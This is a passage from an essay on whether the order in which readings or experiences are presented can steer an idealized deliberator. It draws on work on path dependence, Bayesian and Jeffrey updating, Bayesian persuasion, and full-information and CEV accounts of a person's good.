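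A second example comes from studies in the early 1970s, in which Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to compare two bets. The first gave an 80 per cent chance of winning $2 and otherwise lost $1. The second gave a 20 per cent chance of winning $9 and otherwise lost 50 cents. Each bet is worth $1.40 on average. People tended to prefer playing the first bet but to ask a higher price for selling the second. In a casino study with bets like these, 81 per cent of the participants who chose the safer bet over the riskier one put a higher price on the riskier one. Gold and List explain this reversal by proposing that choosing leads people to start with the probabilities, while pricing leads them to start with the payoffs. They cite some direct evidence from a 1989 study in which David Schkade and Eric Johnson monitored what people looked at. Participants who showed the reversal spent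 more of their time looking at the payoffs when pricing bets than when choosing between them.

This evidence gives only limited support to the idea that order alone can steer a deliberation. The disease experiment changed the wording and did not control the order of anyone's thoughts. Gold and List hypothesize that order explains how the wording affected people's choices. The two descriptions also went to different groups, so nobody had to reconcile opposite choices. Most importantly for idealized deliberation, the people in Gold and List's account stop before they have considered all the relevant propositions, whereas the person with 365 readings considers everything before giving a verdict. If different orders still lead that person to different verdicts, it must be because they kept some earlier judgments after considering the later material.

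Gold and List also leave open how many of the logically possible paths another person could induce. For example, they regard it as an empirical question whether people ever reject a factual claim because it conflicts with a moral principle accepted earlier, and they do not rule out that this happens. The answer matters for the national service case, since some of its paths end with the person denying that service reduces crime.

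### Going back over earlier judgments

A reflective person might be less willing to let earlier judgments decide later ones. If they find that freedom for young people seems to rule out national service, they could reconsider how much freedom young people should have. List's reasons for giving priority to earlier judgments mostly concern institutions. A court may have to follow precedent, a government may lose credibility by breaking commitments, and a decision may be too expensive to reverse. None of these reasons obviously applies to a person thinking in private for a simulated year.

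Both of List's papers on the subject mention the alternative, in which a person who meets a conflict keeps the new judgment and revises earlier ones. List calls this *priority to the present*, and he and Gold call it the *modus tollens* rule. In *The Logic of Framing* (2015), Michiel den Haan argues for a related view, that framing is path dependence in a *non-monotonic* process, one in which a further consideration can make a person withdraw an earlier conclusion. He also thinks it is sometimes reasonable to respond to how someone has presented a problem.

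Order still matters if new judgments override old ones. If the person rebuilds their position at each step by starting with the newest proposition and working backwards, keeping every earlier one that still fits, they end up with exactly the views they would have reached by giving priority to past judgments and taking the propositions in reverse order. In the national service example, List's first order now leads to approval and his second to rejection. The sequencer can get either verdict under either rule, but needs to know which rule the person follows, much as an agenda setter needs to know whether voters look ahead.

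The person might instead finish the whole path and then review each judgment in turn, holding the other four fixed. Suppose they reached the end of List's first order, so that they reject R and "if Q, then R". When they reconsider R, P and "if P, then not R" still rule it out. "If Q, then R" is still false given that they accept Q and reject R. They have no reason to change the other three judgments, which agree with their initial dispositions. A person who had reached the opposite verdict through the second order would also keep all five judgments. The same is true at any endpoint of priority to the past, because the person still holds the judgments that overruled an initial disposition, and these would overrule it again.

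To escape, the person has to consider changing several judgments at once. One way is to look for a consistent position that overrules as few of the initial dispositions as possible. This resembles, but is much simpler than, *reflective equilibrium*, in which a person adjusts general principles and particular judgments until they fit together. Approving of national service requires overruling only one disposition, either P or "if P, then not R", while rejecting it requires overruling both R and one of the premises about crime. A person who makes this comparison will therefore approve of national service whatever order the propositions come in.

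| How the person handles conflicts | Orders ending in approval | Orders ending in rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier judgments win | 92 | 28 |
| Newer judgments win | 92 | 28 |
| Earlier judgments win, followed by a review of one judgment at a time | 92 | 28 |
| The person compares whole positions and overrules as few dispositions as possible | 120 | 0 |

Comparing whole positions protects the person from the sequencer in this example, but it does not always give an answer. If the person had no initial disposition on R, they could restore consistency by giving up any one of the four premises. Two of those choices lead to approval and two to rejection. They could break the tie by asking which premise they hold least firmly, provided the order of the material has not affected that. Counting overruled dispositions also gives power to whoever writes the list of propositions. If there were three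 arguments from freedom, each with its own two premises, the person would have to overrule three dispositions to approve of national service and still only two to reject it.

Some people may not try to restore consistency. Gold and List cite a 1995 study by Lisa Ordóñez and colleagues in which some participants kept their choices even after the experimenters pointed out the inconsistency. An idealized version of such a person might be more willing to revise, but this is a further assumption about what improvement involves.

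Whether idealization protects a person from the sequencer depends on how it makes them consistent. If it replaced them with someone whose dispositions were consistent and deductively closed, List's theorem implies that the order of propositions would not affect that person's conclusions. But an actual person with the dispositions in the national service example could become consistent in four ways without rejecting more than necessary, meaning that restoring any rejected proposition would create a contradiction. The person would approve of national service in two of these cases and reject it in the other two. Better reasoning would help them find all four, but they could not choose among them by logic alone.

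A person could make the choice independently of order by comparing complete positions under a standard chosen in advance. Someone would still have to choose the standard, and the person would have to avoid settling anything until they had seen all the material. This seems a poor description of a year of reading, or of the learning and growing up together that Yudkowsky has in mind. People in those situations would probably resolve many conflicts as they met them, in the order the sequencer had set. Their final views could still be entirely consistent. Both of List's paths end with a complete set of judgments that is free of contradiction and includes everything it implies about the five propositions, so someone who checked only the final views could not tell that a different order would have reversed the verdict.

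## Probabilistic models of when the order of evidence matters

In List's model, a person accepts or rejects each proposition when they come to it. People can also hold beliefs by degree and become a little more or less confident with each reading. Under the standard rule for updating confidence, the order of the readings makes no difference.

### Why order drops out of Bayes' rule

The standard rule for updating on evidence is *conditionalization*. A person who learns E changes their confidence in a claim H from p(H) to p(H | E), the probability they already gave H on the supposition that E is true. If they then learn F, their confidence becomes p(H | E and F). Learning F before E gives the same probability, because "E and F" is the same supposition as "F and E". Conditionalization is therefore *commutative*, meaning that the order of the evidence doesn't affect the final result.

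We can also write the rule in terms of odds:

odds(H | E and F) = odds(H) × P(E | H)/P(E | ¬H) × P(F | H and E)/P(F | ¬H and E)

Each fraction is a *likelihood ratio*, or how many times as likely the evidence is if H is true as if H is false. Reordering independent pieces of evidence only changes the order in which the person multiplies the same numbers. If the pieces aren't independent, each ratio can depend on the evidence that came before it, but the product stays the same. For instance, if two newspapers print the same press release, whichever one a person reads first changes their mind, and the other adds nothing.

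The order of sentences naturally affects what people conclude from them. *Commutativity of probabilistic belief revision* (2025) gives the example of "Alice is sick" and "Bob visits Alice". In that order, Bob seems kind, but in the reverse order he may seem to have made her ill. A Bayesian (someone who follows the rule above) would draw the same conclusion from both versions, unless they thought the speaker had chosen the order for a reason.

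A perfect Bayesian who finished all 365 readings would therefore reach the same verdict in any order. A sequencer can steer someone by order alone only if that person departs from this ideal.

### Stopping before the end

In the simplest model where order matters, the person stops before reading everything. Suppose they initially think a claim is as likely to be true as false, and there are six independent readings. Three favour the claim 3 to 1, meaning that each is three times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. The other three oppose it 3 to 1. After all six, the person is back at 50 per cent, but after only two favourable readings, the odds are 9 to 1, or 90 per cent. If the person stops on reaching either 90 or 10 per cent, a sequencer can produce either verdict by choosing the first two readings.

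If the order were random, the person would stop at 90 per cent three times in ten, stop at 10 per cent three times in ten, and otherwise read everything. Stopping early wouldn't be irrational, because someone who has seen two favourable readings and has no idea what the others contain should be 90 per cent confident. If a claim is false and starts at even odds, the probability that a Bayesian who reads in random order ever reaches 90 per cent confidence in it is at most one in nine, however many readings there are. This limit doesn't apply when a sequencer has looked at the readings before putting them in order.

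### Evidence that nobody is certain of

Conditionalization treats evidence as certain, but a lot of evidence is not. A glance at a jellybean in dim light might leave someone 80 per cent confident that it is red, without making them certain of anything. Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule for such cases in 1965. If an experience changes a person's confidence in E to q(E), *Jeffrey conditionalization* sets their confidence in any other claim H to

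p(H | E) × q(E) + p(H | ¬E) × q(¬E)

If 90 per cent of red jellybeans and 10 per cent of the others taste of cherry, someone who is 80 per cent confident that a particular jellybean is red should be 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 per cent confident that it tastes of cherry.

This rule is not commutative. If one experience sets q(E) to 80 per cent and another sets it to 30 per cent, the person ends with whichever number came last. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) describes a case in which the second piece of evidence "overwrites" the first. If a person adopted the confidence level of each author they read, the sequencer could steer them just by choosing the last author.

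Lange (2000), in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative*, denied that this dependence on order is a fault. Weisberg, in *Commutativity or Holism*, explains Lange's argument with the jellybean. Suppose one glance takes a person from 10 to 80 per cent confidence that it is red, and a second takes them from 80 to 90. If the numbers are reversed, the first glance takes them from 10 to 90 and the second takes them down to 80. The jellybean must then have looked less red on the second glance than they expected, so these experiences are different from the original ones, and it isn't surprising that they lead to a different result.

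The first glance originally multiplied the person's odds by 36, and the second by 2.25. If the glances are reversed, the person goes from 10 to 20 per cent and then to 90, which is where they ended before. Carl Wagner proposed treating two people as having learned the same thing when their odds change by the same factor. Petersen (2008) sets out this rule in *Comments on Carl Wagner's Jeffrey Conditioning and External Bayesianity*. If each experience multiplies a person's odds by a fixed factor, Jeffrey's rule commutes too.

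In *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism*, Cassell (2019) argues that Lange's defence fails because it implies that the inputs to Jeffrey's rule are defective in a way that those of ordinary conditionalization are not. The rule is at fault either because its inputs don't commute or because they are of the wrong kind. In either case, someone trying to resist a sequencer should record how much each reading changed the odds, and not just how confident they felt after finishing it.

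This is harder when one reading affects how much the person should trust another. In Weisberg's main example, someone is 10 per cent confident that a jellybean is red. They glance at it, it looks red, and their confidence rises to 80 per cent. They then notice that the lights are tinted red, so their confidence should fall back to about 10 per cent. But they considered the lighting and the jellybean's colour unrelated before they looked, and if the glance simply raises their confidence that it is red, Jeffrey's rule keeps the two unrelated. Noticing the lights therefore leaves them at 80 per cent. If they had noticed the lights first, they would have ignored the jellybean's appearance and stayed at 10 per cent. A sequencer could exploit the same weakness by choosing whether to place an exposé of a laboratory before or after the laboratory's study of pain in fish.

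Weisberg concludes that neither form of conditionalization can be both commutative and *holistic*, where a holistic rule always allows background beliefs to affect what an experience supports. Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism*, replies that Weisberg applies the rule to the wrong set of possibilities, and that later discoveries can undermine a belief if the person uses the right set. In the example, the glance would have to change the person's confidence in combinations such as "red jellybean, normal lights" and "white jellybean, red lights". Gallow accepts more of Weisberg's argument and proposes a new updating rule for evidence whose meaning depends on one's theories. Wagner's solution seems workable for jellybeans, but it requires readers to think of the ways a source might prove unreliable while they are still reading it.

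Disagreement with other people raises a similar problem. *Conciliatory* views hold that someone who disagrees with an equally competent person should move towards that person's opinion. Gardiner argues in *The Commutativity of Evidence* that, as these views are usually understood, the order of meetings matters. For example, suppose someone is 20 per cent confident that a ban on animal farming is justified, and splits the difference with everyone they meet. If they meet someone at 80 per cent and then someone at 40, they move to 50 and then 45. In the other order, they move to 30 and then 55. A plain average of the three original opinions would give about 47 per cent in either order.

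### Memory and competing experts

A person may also read everything and then forget some of it. Suppose the three favourable readings come first and the three opposing ones last, but the person remembers only the last four at the verdict. They then have one favourable reading and three opposing ones, which puts them at 10 per cent. The same order would have taken someone who stops early to 90 per cent, so the sequencer has to know which weakness the person has. For independent readings like these, the person could protect themselves by writing down the current odds after each one, since those odds and the next reading are all they need to apply Bayes' rule.

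Another difficulty arises when the person doesn't have a single set of starting probabilities. Kovach (2015), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, studies someone who consults several experts with different probabilities. After an event happens, the person keeps only the experts who gave it at least some fraction ρ of the highest probability that any expert gave it, and applies Bayes' rule to their opinions. Setting ρ = 0 keeps every expert, while ρ = 1 keeps only those who gave the event the highest probability.

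One of Kovach's examples shows how this can make order matter. In the adapted version below, a detective has four suspects and two experts. Each number is the percentage chance that a suspect is guilty.

| | Suspect 1 | Suspect 2 | Suspect 3 | Suspect 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Second expert | 25 | 12.5 | 50 | 12.5 |

The detective uses ρ = 1. If she first learns that Suspect 4 has an alibi, the second expert looks better, because that expert gave Suspect 4 an 87.5 per cent chance of being innocent and the first expert gave 75 per cent. She drops the first expert. When she then learns that Suspect 3 also has an alibi, she uses the second expert's figures and ends up with Suspect 1 at 67 per cent likely to be guilty and Suspect 2 at 33 per cent. But if she learns about Suspect 3 first, the second expert looks worse, because that expert gave Suspect 3 only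 a 50 per cent chance of being innocent. She drops the second expert and ends up with Suspects 1 and 2 at 50 per cent each.

Kovach describes this as a primacy effect, because an early inference about whom to trust continues to affect later judgments. Psychologists have also found that order affects people's judgments, and Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn have a well-known model of how. In Kovach's model, only ρ = 0 guarantees that order doesn't matter for every set of experts, but the person must then keep listening to experts who predicted badly. Alternatively, whenever they learn something, they can return to the full panel and judge everyone on all the evidence so far. The detective would then keep the first expert in either order, because the first expert gave a 50 per cent chance to both suspects being innocent and the second gave 37.5 per cent. The reader of 365 texts would have to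 reconsider whom to trust every day for a year.

### When a reading changes what a person values

All these models are about beliefs. Kovach explicitly assumes that a person's tastes stay the same when they learn something, so their preferences change only because their beliefs do. But a memoir by a slaughterhouse worker might make someone care more about animals without changing their estimate of any fact. Conditionalization doesn't cover this kind of change, so the proof that order makes no difference doesn't apply to it.

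Some changes in values would have the same combined effect in either order, but others wouldn't. Suppose a person gives animal welfare a weight of 1 and farmers' livelihoods a weight of 3.5, and will favour a ban if the first weight exceeds the second. The memoir adds 1 to the weight they give animals, and a philosophical essay doubles it. If they read the memoir first, the weight rises to 2 and then 4, so they favour a ban. If they read the essay first, it rises to 2 and then 3, so they oppose one. Order wouldn't matter if both texts doubled the weight or if both added to it. No general theorem establishes which of these cases is closer to what happens when people read.

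A Bayesian could respond that values are beliefs about what matters. The memoir would then be evidence about how much animals matter, with a likelihood ratio like any other evidence, and the order would not affect the conclusion. This works if there is a fact about what matters that is independent of the deliberation. It is less clear that it works if the endpoint of the deliberation determines what matters, since different orders could lead to different endpoints and leave no single fact to gather evidence about.

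New ideas cause a related problem even for beliefs. To conditionalize, a person must already have some view of how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis. Someone who has never thought of a hypothesis can't have such a view, and when they think of it, they must decide how plausible it was before they saw the evidence. What they have already read may influence that decision.

### How much a sender can gain from a Bayesian

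Economists who study persuasion usually hold the listener's values fixed and ask how much a speaker (the *sender*) can gain by controlling the information that the listener (the *receiver*) gets. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that the sender can gain a lot even when the receiver makes no mistakes.

In their main example, a prosecutor wants to convict as many defendants as possible, and a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so without any evidence she acquits everyone. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate, such as which witnesses to call or which forensic tests to run, and must report the full result honestly. If he chose an investigation that always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30 per cent of defendants.

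He can double this by choosing an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. When the judge sees such a result, she is exactly 50 per cent confident of guilt, so she convicts. She convicts 60 people, knowing that half of them are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

The prosecutor can't do better than this, because a Bayesian's confidence after an investigation must on average equal her confidence before it. Here, the judge ends up 50 per cent confident in 60 per cent of cases and at zero in the other 40 per cent, which averages to 30 per cent. The prosecutor also has to know how confident the judge is at the start. If she began at 29 per cent, the same result would take her only to 48.8 per cent, and she would acquit everybody. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) examines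 a prosecutor who doesn't know the judge's starting probability.

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, a sender chooses what the receiver can find out. The sender gains nothing more by revealing it in steps, because for any sequence of investigations there is a single one that leaves a Bayesian with the same final beliefs equally often. A sender can sometimes reach the same maximum by controlling when the evidence stops. Kamenica and Gentzkow cite earlier work by Isabelle Brocas and Juan Carrillo on a sender who controls the flow of public information from a series of simple tests. Suppose each test is right three times in four and the claim starts at even odds. A sender who keeps testing until the receiver is 90 per cent confident of the claim will always succeed if it is true and will succeed one time in nine if it is false, or about 56 per cent of the time overall. The best single investigation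 does no better, since 0.5/0.9 is also about 56 per cent.

### Persuasion in steps

Steps can help the sender when the receiver isn't a perfect Bayesian. Azrieli and Das (2026), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, illustrate this with a *conservative* receiver, who works out what Bayes' rule recommends but doesn't go all the way there. After each piece of information, their new confidence is

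α × (old confidence) + (1 − α) × (what Bayes' rule gives, starting from the old confidence)

where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, they always move halfway. The result becomes the starting point for the next step.

This is enough to make order matter for someone who reads and remembers everything. A conservative person with α = 0.5 who takes the six readings described earlier ends at 43.5 per cent if the favourable ones come first and at 56.5 per cent if the opposing ones do. Later readings count for more, so a sequencer who wants the person to believe the claim should put the favourable readings last. The difference could decide a close question but would hardly overcome a large imbalance in the evidence.

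The sender in the model has much more power than this, because they can use earlier results to choose what to reveal at each step and can stop whenever they like. Azrieli and Das return to the prosecutor, now with a judge who starts at 25 per cent and has α = 0.5. With one investigation, he can get convictions in a third of cases, compared with half for a Bayesian judge, so her caution protects her at first. But when an investigation proves that a defendant is innocent, she moves only halfway to zero, from 25 to 12.5 per cent, so the prosecutor can keep going. He might order a test that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for one in 49 of the innocent. If it points to guilt, Bayes' rule gives 87.5 per cent, the judge moves halfway there, to 50, and she convicts someone whom the first investigation had cleared. This extra test raises the conviction rate from 33.3 to 34.7 per cent.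 More tests can raise it further, but Azrieli and Das show that it can never exceed 62.5 per cent.

A sender can also repeat good news. Suppose the sender wants the receiver to be as confident as possible that a claim is true, and can prove it true or false. The receiver starts at 50 per cent. A single announcement doesn't help on average, because the receiver moves to 75 per cent if the claim is true and 25 per cent if it is false. But the sender can stop after bad news and repeat good news. One repetition takes the receiver to 87.5 per cent when the claim is true, which raises their average confidence to about 56 per cent.

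Azrieli and Das prove that steps help the sender in several standard settings, for many updating rules besides the conservative one. The proofs rely mainly on the assumptions that the receiver never rules anything out completely and that enough repetition of the same evidence eventually convinces them. When the receiver has only two options and the sender always prefers the same one, steps help in every case if and only if the updating rule also ensures that the receiver's starting belief lies within the range spanned by the beliefs an investigation could leave them with. If a rule violates this condition, there are cases where every possible result of some investigation pushes the receiver towards the sender's preferred option, so one investigation is enough.

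Presenting evidence in steps can also help the receiver. A receiver with α = 0.8 might start at 50 per cent confidence and need to be two-thirds confident before acting. Seeing a proof once raises their confidence to 60 per cent, and seeing it again raises it to 68 per cent, which is enough for them to act. A teacher who wants them to act on the truth should therefore repeat the proof, so a rule against repetition would block honest teaching as well as manipulation.

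The sender gains nothing from choosing the order if the receiver applies Bayes' rule throughout and is cautious only once, at the end. A person who wants to be conservative could, for example, keep exact odds during the year and discount them on the last day. Other tricks might still work. Azrieli and Das discuss research on people who treat related pieces of evidence as independent, like someone who counts the same press release twice. The order doesn't affect what such people believe, but a sender who can choose how the pieces are related can lead them to almost any belief.

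### Treating the order as evidence

A deliberator who knows that somebody chose the order can ask why. The judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example does something similar when she takes the design of the investigation into account. Kamenica (2019) describes the people in such models as decision makers who understand how the information they receive comes about.

This can protect someone who would otherwise stop early. Assume that each of six readings independently has a three-in-four chance of pointing the right way, and that the person knows the sequencer has seen them all and put every favourable one first. When the first two readings are favourable, the person learns only that at least two of the six are. The chance of that is 99.5 per cent if the claim is true and 46.6 per cent if it is false, so they should be 68 per cent confident instead of 90, and should keep reading. If the first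 three are favourable and the fourth is not, they can infer that the last two also oppose the claim, and return to 50 per cent without reading them. If there were 365 readings to choose from, they would learn almost nothing from two favourable ones at the start, since any sequencer could find two.

To make these calculations, the person has to know how many readings there were to choose from, whether the sequencer had seen them, which verdict the sequencer wants, and what rule the sequencer follows to get it. A mistake about any of these can leave the person with the wrong level of confidence. If the order was in fact random, for example, a person who suspects manipulation will stay at 68 per cent when the evidence justifies 90.

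A sequencer can also exploit misplaced suspicion. Suppose the person believes that favourable readings always come first, but the sequencer wants them to reject the claim. The sequencer can open with a single opposing reading, which leads the person to infer that there are no favourable ones. Their confidence in the claim would fall to about 0.1 per cent after that reading, even if three of the other five support it. They would have done better to read all six without considering the sequencer.

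Someone who knows everything about the sequencer's methods will not be misled on average, but can still be steered. The judge knows everything about the prosecutor's methods, and the prosecutor still gets twice as many convictions as he would by revealing the truth.

The calculations also assume that the truth of the claim doesn't depend on the deliberation. If the claim is that this person would favour a ban at the end of the year, the order of the readings may help make it true. If the person learned that the sequencer wanted a ban, they might distrust their verdict, but they wouldn't learn what they would have concluded otherwise, because without the sequencer they would still have read the texts in some order.

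## Philosophical arguments on whether ideal reflection has one endpoint

Railton's adviser already knows what each of a person's possible lives would be like. In the 1990s, several philosophers asked how anyone could learn this. If the adviser has to learn about the lives one at a time, something must determine the order, and the order may affect the advice.

### Learning what each life is like

Philosophers call theories like Railton's *full-information accounts* of a person's good. Rosati (1995) explains their appeal. A person who could see every life open to them, instead of judging from a limited perspective, could come to prefer one life, or several that tie for best. This seems to provide a standard for comparing lives that are otherwise very hard to compare, even if nobody could apply it in practice. Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach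 is unworkable.

Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson (writing as crazy88) trace his argument to the claims that a person can't evaluate some lives without experiencing them, and that experiencing one life can bias their experience of another. Suppose Inés has to choose between staying in the fishing village where she grew up and becoming a war reporter. Her adviser tries both lives and remembers the first while living the second. If the adviser is a reporter first, she will know the village only as someone who has come back from wars. She may find it peaceful or trivial, but she won't learn what it is like for someone who never left. If she lives in the village first, she will arrive at her first war with forty years of quiet habits. Each order gives her a different idea of both lives, and ten lives could be tried in more than 3.6 million orders.

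The adviser could use the best order if there were one, but reasons for preferring an order usually depend on a view about which lives are good. Someone might put the quiet lives first because excitement could make the adviser unable to appreciate them, or put the exciting lives first because a long quiet life could make the adviser too timid to enjoy them. A theory that relied on either reason would assume part of the answer it was supposed to provide.

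Order can also distort much simpler comparisons. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, considers how to find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. A careful tester would cleanse the person's palate between flavours, make sure they were equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that the taste of toothpaste didn't always spoil the same flavour. This works because the test doesn't change the person's tastes. Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's paper, uses ice cream to explain why she thinks lives are different. Eating liquorice ice cream doesn't give anyone new tastes, but a person deciding whether to spend her life noticing other people's feelings or ignoring them is also deciding which of her sensibilities will develop and which will wither. Removing the effects of such a life would also remove the understanding it was meant to provide.

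Some of these distortions may still be removable. Sobel worries that an adviser who has known a nearly perfect existence might see an ordinary life as we might see our own life after severe brain damage, and conclude that the ordinary person would be better off dead. Yudkowsky, in a comment on Muehlhauser and Williamson's article *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, suspects that this reaction arises because people typically weigh a loss 2 to 2.5 times as heavily as an equal gain. At a ratio of 2, moving from a life worth 10 to a life worth 6 feels like a loss of 8, while the reverse move feels like a gain of 4. Yudkowsky proposes converting such reactions into judgments about the outcomes themselves before asking for advice. This would remove one source of order effects, but not those that arise because living a life has changed what the adviser cares about.

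### Forgetting each life, or knowing them all at once

Sobel considers amnesia the most plausible repair. The adviser lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and gets all the memories back at the end. Inés's adviser would then experience war and forty years in the village, each without any memory of the other.

Amnesia prevents one life from affecting how the adviser experiences the next, but the adviser still has to compare the lives after the memories return. Sobel objects that suddenly remembering a life may be very different from living it. An adviser who remembers a hundred lives will recall the village from a perspective that nobody in the village had, and may be no better at judging it than an adviser who remembered everything throughout. Sobel also thinks the process might drive the adviser insane. We could require the adviser to stay sane, but as Muehlhauser and Williamson point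 out, perhaps anyone similar enough to Inés to serve as her adviser would go mad, which would leave no suitable adviser. If the memories come back one at a time, the original problem also returns, because the first ones could affect how the adviser interprets the rest.

An adviser who received all the information at once would avoid the problem of order, but Rosati argues that nobody could fully appreciate very different lives while remaining a particular person. Norlin puts Rosati's point this way: the adviser would have to be such a chameleon that she had no independent personality with which to prefer one life to another. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's related remark that the limitations these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". So an adviser may need a history of experiences to have any point of view, and that point of view may depend partly on the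 order of the experiences. Norlin thinks Rosati has shown only that an adviser who receives all the information at once is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible.

Other critics think Sobel and Rosati ask too much of the adviser, or treat her too much like an ordinary human. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a survey of the debate, presents as the most basic complaint that Sobel requires the adviser never to make a mistake, which no moral theory could guarantee. It also describes several attempts to rescue the adviser. Stephen Campbell, in a 2006 thesis, has her compare lives in pairs and award points, and accepts that the final ranking will be imprecise. If she makes every comparison, the order of the pairs need not matter, because no life drops out after losing once. But if her preferences among three lives form a cycle, each wins once, and counting wins leaves them tied.

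Some replies deny that the adviser has to be changed by what she learns. Anton Tupa argued, also in 2006, that she could judge a life from true propositions about it without adopting the viewpoint of the person living it. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about heroin. A version of him who was addicted would think heroin a great idea, but he doesn't want his extrapolated self to feel that pull. He would rather have his current values judge the addiction, with full knowledge of what it does to people. Beaulieu defends full-information accounts differently in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*. He treats a person's ideals about what kind of person to be as part of their motivations, and according to Gwern, he welcomes changes in desire that come from learning more.

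If the adviser's current values stay fixed and she only learns facts, the results about Bayesian updating apply, and the order of the facts makes no difference. But she also can't grow, because if a memoir made her more compassionate, that change would have no authority unless she already approved of it under her present values. CEV refers to what people would want if they had grown up further together, so it can't avoid order effects by keeping everyone's values fixed.

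### A parliament of possible selves

Muehlhauser and Williamson were interested in these objections because an AI might have to work out each individual's extrapolated wishes, or *personal CEV*, before it could combine everyone's. They think the theories Sobel criticizes need an acceptable answer in every case because they define what is good for a person, while personal CEV only has to help an AI find this out with reasonable accuracy. An occasional error might not prevent a good outcome.

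This makes order effects less serious if there is an independently correct answer for the AI to find. But if the reply a person would give under improved conditions is right by definition, as Yudkowsky originally proposed, we can't call an order effect a small error until we know which order gives the right reply.

Muehlhauser and Williamson discuss a repair inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI would simulate many versions of a person, starting from different points in the person's life and developing along different paths. Some of these versions would sit in a parliament, where they would vote and make trades, so there would be no need to find a single order. This provides an answer to another of Sobel's objections, that fully informed versions of someone at different times may give conflicting advice. It also makes amnesia unnecessary, since no member has to experience every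 life. The objection about being better off dead may remain.

The parliament could contain versions of the person who had read the 365 readings in different orders. Suppose 60 per cent of possible orders lead to support for a ban on raising animals for food. A parliament of 101 members drawn at random would vote for a ban about 98 per cent of the time. If the orders divided almost evenly, the result would depend on which members happened to be drawn. A sequencer who had to use random orders would have little control over the vote, but one who could select the members could fill the parliament with supporters or opponents.

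Muehlhauser and Williamson accept that choosing the members may require care. For instance, if most of the lives a person could live would drive them insane, choosing at random might lead to "a vote by the mad". The members also have no complete basis for comparing their lives, because none of them has lived all of them. A reader of *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* asked why a vote should settle conflicts within a person when people don't accept a vote as the final answer to conflicts of value between persons. This question is particularly relevant to order. Sixty per cent of orders lead to a ban, but that figure is a count of ways to arrange the readings, and it isn't obvious why it should make a ban right for the person.

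### Which procedure is the ideal one

In a 2021 essay, Carlsmith argues that the same difficulty arises for every attempt to specify the idealization process. He discusses *idealizing subjectivism*, the view that something is valuable relative to a person because they would have certain attitudes towards it after some process of idealization. On this view, the result of the process determines what is valuable, so nobody can choose a process by checking its results against an independent truth.

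In one of his cases, an altruist learns that a certain novel regularly turns its readers into egoists and would do the same to her. The novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors. She now regards this change as something like brainwashing, but after reading the novel she would regard it as an insight. If she asks what an ideal version of herself would think, she first has to decide whether that version has read the novel.

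If full information were required, she would eventually read the novel, along with everything else. Carlsmith doubts that this would settle the matter, because reading the same things in a different order might lead her to very different values. He compares this to ordinary life, in which someone might fall in love with a medical student who likes the Stoics and cryptocurrency, move with the student to Delaware, read Seneca, and start spending time with libertarians. Full information might not stop such accidents from shaping her values, and it wouldn't tell her how much weight to give simple principles when they conflict with her intuitions about particular cases.

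She could instead choose a procedure using the attitudes she has now, but these may conflict too. Carlsmith suggests that the sort of moral parliament a person would set up could depend on the weather, what they ate for breakfast, or which books they had read and in what order. Treating her present views about procedures as final would also mean she could not be wrong about them, yet she might endorse a procedure that locked in false beliefs on the first day.

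The remaining option is to use the procedure she would choose after idealization, but this requires another procedure to identify the idealized chooser. Looking for a procedure that its own idealized chooser would endorse doesn't help much, because a person brainwashed into wanting only paperclips might sincerely describe the brainwashing as enlightenment. Adding further checks has no natural stopping point either. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of a person thinking for a thousand years while ten more copies check every step, and asks why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years.

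Sobel's reply to David Enoch gives subjectivists a partial answer. Enoch argued in 2005 that they have no good reason to idealize at all. If the reading on a watch determined what time it was, he said, there would be no point in making sure its battery was charged. Sobel replies that informed preferences deserve more authority because information gives a person a more accurate understanding of what each option would be like. This explains why an order that leaves someone with a false picture of village life is worse than one that doesn't, but it gives no reason to choose between two orders that both leave an accurate picture yet lead the person to prefer different things.

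A 2022 paper in *Synthese* uses a character named Greenie to show how far apart the endpoints of ideal reflection could be. Greenie wants health, happiness, interesting work and good relationships, and has a very strong desire to protect the environment. With full information and consistent desires, she might become a conservationist, a marine biologist, a climate scientist or an investor in green technology. She might also become an eco-terrorist who finds her work meaningful and gets on well with her colleagues. All of these ideal selves develop from Greenie's actual desires, but the conservationist would be horrified by the terrorist's violence and despised by the terrorist for doing so little.

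The paper gives two main reasons for not choosing the ideal self who most resembles Greenie as she is. Several ideal selves may be equally close to her, depending on whether we count her values, measure their strength or look at how long she has held them. And we idealized her because her present views might be mistaken, so closeness to them isn't obviously a merit.

### Spread and muddle

Yudkowsky anticipated some of this disagreement in his 2004 work on CEV. He distinguished spread from *muddle*, which is inconsistency within a person's wishes, such as not wanting a banana if they got one but complaining if they didn't. Under his proposal, the AI should act on wishes that many people strongly share and that have little spread or muddle, and it should require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. In an example from Arbital, nearly all extrapolated humans might want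 not to be turned into paperclips, even if they never agreed about the best pizza toppings.

If different orders led the person in the simulated year to opposite verdicts on a ban, their wishes would have a large spread, and the AI should give their verdict little weight. The AI has to try several orders to discover this, because a single simulated year produces only one verdict. Yudkowsky says that evaluating a spread of possibilities was always part of the plan for CEV. But the AI will still underestimate the spread if it tries only orders that lead to similar verdicts. Muddle can be equally hard to see at the end of a deliberation, because the person may have removed it along the way, as in List's national service example.

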